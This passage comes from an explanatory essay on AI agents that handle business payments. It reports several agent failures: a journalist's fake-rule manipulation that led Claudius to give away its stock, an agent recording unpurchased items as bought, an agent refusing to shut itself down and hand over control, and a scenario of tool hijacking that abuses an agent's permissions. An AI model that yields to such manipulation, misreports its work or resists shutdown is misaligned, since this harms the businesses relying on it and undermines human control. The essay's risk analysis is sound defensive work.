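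Anthropic counts the procedures among its most effective changes. But it also changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and employees grew tired of asking for discounts, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

A second agent, which acted as chief executive and approved financial decisions, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and, as one would expect, had many of the same weaknesses. A third agent, which sold only custom merchandise, did better, and Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear division of duties.

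The improvements raised average performance without removing the worst mistakes. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. An agent that can make promises can make both mistakes even without access to a bank account.

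Anthropic then let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* test the setups from both phases. One of them told Claudius that it was violating a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. All prices then fell to zero, according to an extract on FlowingData. The newsletter NextDraft quotes the newspaper's report that the agent gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5. The loss came to hundreds of dollars. The experiment was well designed in this respect, because the small stakes kept the loss bearable when the agent's judgment failed.

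Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna chooses the products and prices. Luna ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). An employee says in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that the shop wasn't pushing sales and mainly wanted to learn what goes right and wrong. Andon Labs itself employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so their wages don't depend on Luna's decisions.

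In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested another Andon Labs agent. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead. This is encouraging, but one refusal is little evidence. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they hadn't been. An accounts department should test for this error, because a supplier wrongly marked as "paid" doesn't get its money. The agent also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. It may be right to refuse a stranger, but the refusal shows why a stop button must work without the agent's cooperation.

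### How much authority to risk

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* as joint guidance. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, introduce them incrementally, and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Until standards and tests mature, it says they should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

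Their best argument is that an agent's good record doesn't protect a company from failures that start outside the agent. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action. Thousands of earlier correct purchases would not have revealed this weakness.

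Taken literally, the advice would stop the wholesaler's agent from paying anyone. But the agencies also recommend widening an agent's access and independence gradually and having people approve high-impact actions, which suggests they expect some agents to do more than low-risk tasks. They don't say how small a payment must be to count as low-risk.

The World Economic Forum and Singapore's IMDA would let a company widen an agent's authority as evidence accumulates. One argument for this is that risk depends on an agent's limits as well as its task. An agent that can pay long-standing suppliers at most $10,000 a day may be less dangerous than one that only writes emails but can read every supplier's prices. Another is that an agent confined to harmless work produces no evidence about how it would handle other work. Dayos's three tiers show that a company can combine both views by widening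 authority for some work and keeping the agent away from the rest. However, no practical trial can show that a severe failure is rare enough, so evidence of good behaviour should never be the only reason to raise a limit.

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Approval fatigue supports this argument, since people who must approve many actions tend to check each one less carefully. Anthropic would rather judge oversight by whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. That standard is sensible for work that someone can interrupt or undo, but for an instant payment, the only useful intervention comes before the money leaves.

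Some companies accept more risk to move faster. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told *Fortune* that new companies with almost no human staff threaten established ones. Lichtenberg reports that he thinks agents could take over a company like Walmart in about two years. If he is right, a company that spends those years on small trials may lose its customers to a competitor that didn't. Real trials also reveal problems that nobody would put in a simulation, such as the onion contract, and a new company with little money doesn't risk much by learning this way.

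This argument is strongest when the company bears its own losses, as Andon Labs largely does. If the wholesaler empties its bank account, suppliers and employees who never agreed to the experiment suffer too. The timeline is also a guess, and a shop that isn't pushing sales is weak evidence that such companies could undercut anyone. Petersson's own advice to large companies is fairly cautious. He suggests letting an AI run a shadow copy of the business to see where it fails.

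### What caution costs the wholesaler

The wholesaler can calculate what its precautions cost. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and takes five minutes to handle an invoice by hand (all figures here are invented). Handling 400 invoices a day takes about 33 hours of work and costs $1,000, or $250,000 over a year of 250 working days. The agent can save at most that much, before subtracting the cost of the software.

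| Precaution | Work or loss involved | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Check the 20 daily invoices over $5,000 | Five minutes each | $12,500 |
| Audit 100 payments a day | One minute each | $12,500 |
| Confirm five payments a day to recently changed accounts | Ten minutes each | $6,250 |
| Process every invoice by hand one day a month | $1,000 each time | $12,000 |
| Accept some late payments | One $10,000 invoice a week misses a 2 percent discount | $10,000 |
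| Total | | $53,250 |

The precautions use up about a fifth of the saving and leave $196,750. If a clerk spent a minute approving each of the 400 payments, that alone would cost $50,000 a year. Most of that money would go on checking small payments.

Routine errors could cost far more than the precautions. At an error rate of 1 percent, with no money recovered, the wholesaler would lose $8,000 a day, or $2 million a year. That is eight times what the agent can save. The agent handles 100,000 invoices a year, worth $200 million, so the error rate at which it stops being worthwhile is:

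$196,750 ÷ $200,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

If the wholesaler recovers none of the money lost to errors, it breaks even when the agent makes about one more error per 1,000 invoices than its clerks do. If it recovers nine-tenths of the money, it breaks even at about ten more per 1,000. Getting money back from suppliers may therefore matter as much as preventing mistakes. The promotion gate allows an agent through with an upper bound of 0.1 percent on its error rate, and an agent that really made that many extra errors would save almost nothing unless the wholesaler recovered some of the money.

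The calculation for severe failures is less certain. Without limits, the agent could lose the $3 million in the account, while the wholesaler's limits aim to keep any one loss to $150,000. The difference is $2.85 million, which would pay for the precautions for about 54 years:

$2,850,000 ÷ $53,250 ≈ 54

On average, then, the precautions are worth their cost if they prevent one such loss in 54 years. They would save $250,000 on the $400,000 diversion, so they would have to prevent one about every five years. Nobody can measure how often either failure would happen. Averages also understate the value of the precautions, because a loss above $150,000 would leave the wholesaler unable to pay its bills. People insure their houses for the same reason, even though the average customer pays more than they get back.

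The limits cost almost nothing to run. The expense comes from paying people to handle whatever the limits hold back, and from checking the agent's ordinary work. If the wholesaler wants to save money after a good year, it could audit 50 payments a day instead of 100. This would save $6,250 a year, but it would take longer to notice a rising error rate. Reducing the audit is clearly a better way to save than raising the payment limit to $10,000. The higher limit might save the same amount by halving the number of large invoices to check, but it would also double the half-hour exposure to $250,000, which is more than the wholesaler can afford to lose.

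The wholesaler also gives up about $16,400 for each month the agent spends in trials before it saves the clerks any time, or about $98,000 over six months. The wholesaler can shorten the trials by running the replay and the sandbox during the report-only stage, but not by cutting the canary release to a few days. If the provider replaced the model every three months and each new model restarted the trials, a six-month schedule would never finish, so the wholesaler should repeat only the tests that an update affects.

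### When not to use an agent

The $250,000 saving is relative to using clerks, but the wholesaler has other choices. Pan and colleagues found that only 39 percent of the teams in their survey had compared their agent with existing software or people doing the work. Among practitioners who had evaluated an alternative, 83 percent preferred the agent. This doesn't show that agents are usually the better choice, because teams that chose the alternative would have had no agent to report.

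A fixed program is the better choice when the input has a known format and someone can write down every rule. If a large supplier can send its invoices as structured data, with the order number and amount in labelled fields, a program can match them without a language model. It will treat the same invoice the same way every time, and text hidden in the invoice can't change what it does. The agent is then needed only for suppliers who send scanned letters and unusual layouts. If only a few such invoices remain, clerks could handle them for less than the cost of supervising an agent.

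Sometimes the company can remove the work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering whether to reduce or eliminate low-value processes before automating them. Suppose five suppliers each send 20 invoices a day. If each sent one combined invoice instead, the wholesaler would handle 95 fewer, nearly a quarter of the total. At five minutes each, that saves almost eight hours of clerks' work a day. The combined invoices would be for about $40,000 each, so a clerk would have to check all five, and a mistake in one would cost more. Some suppliers may refuse. But the change needs no new credentials and creates no new way for a stranger to influence a payment.

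Changes of bank details should stay with people for a different reason, which is that an agent would save so little. If three suppliers change banks each week, someone has to make three phone calls whether or not the wholesaler has an agent. The agent would save perhaps a minute of typing each time:

3 × 50 weeks × 1 minute = 150 minutes a year

That is worth $75 a year, while a single false account number could divert $400,000. The wholesaler should therefore drop the last step of its schedule, in which the agent requests changes to bank details, even if the agent passes every test. The agent can still flag letters that mention a new account, since that requires no authority to change the record.
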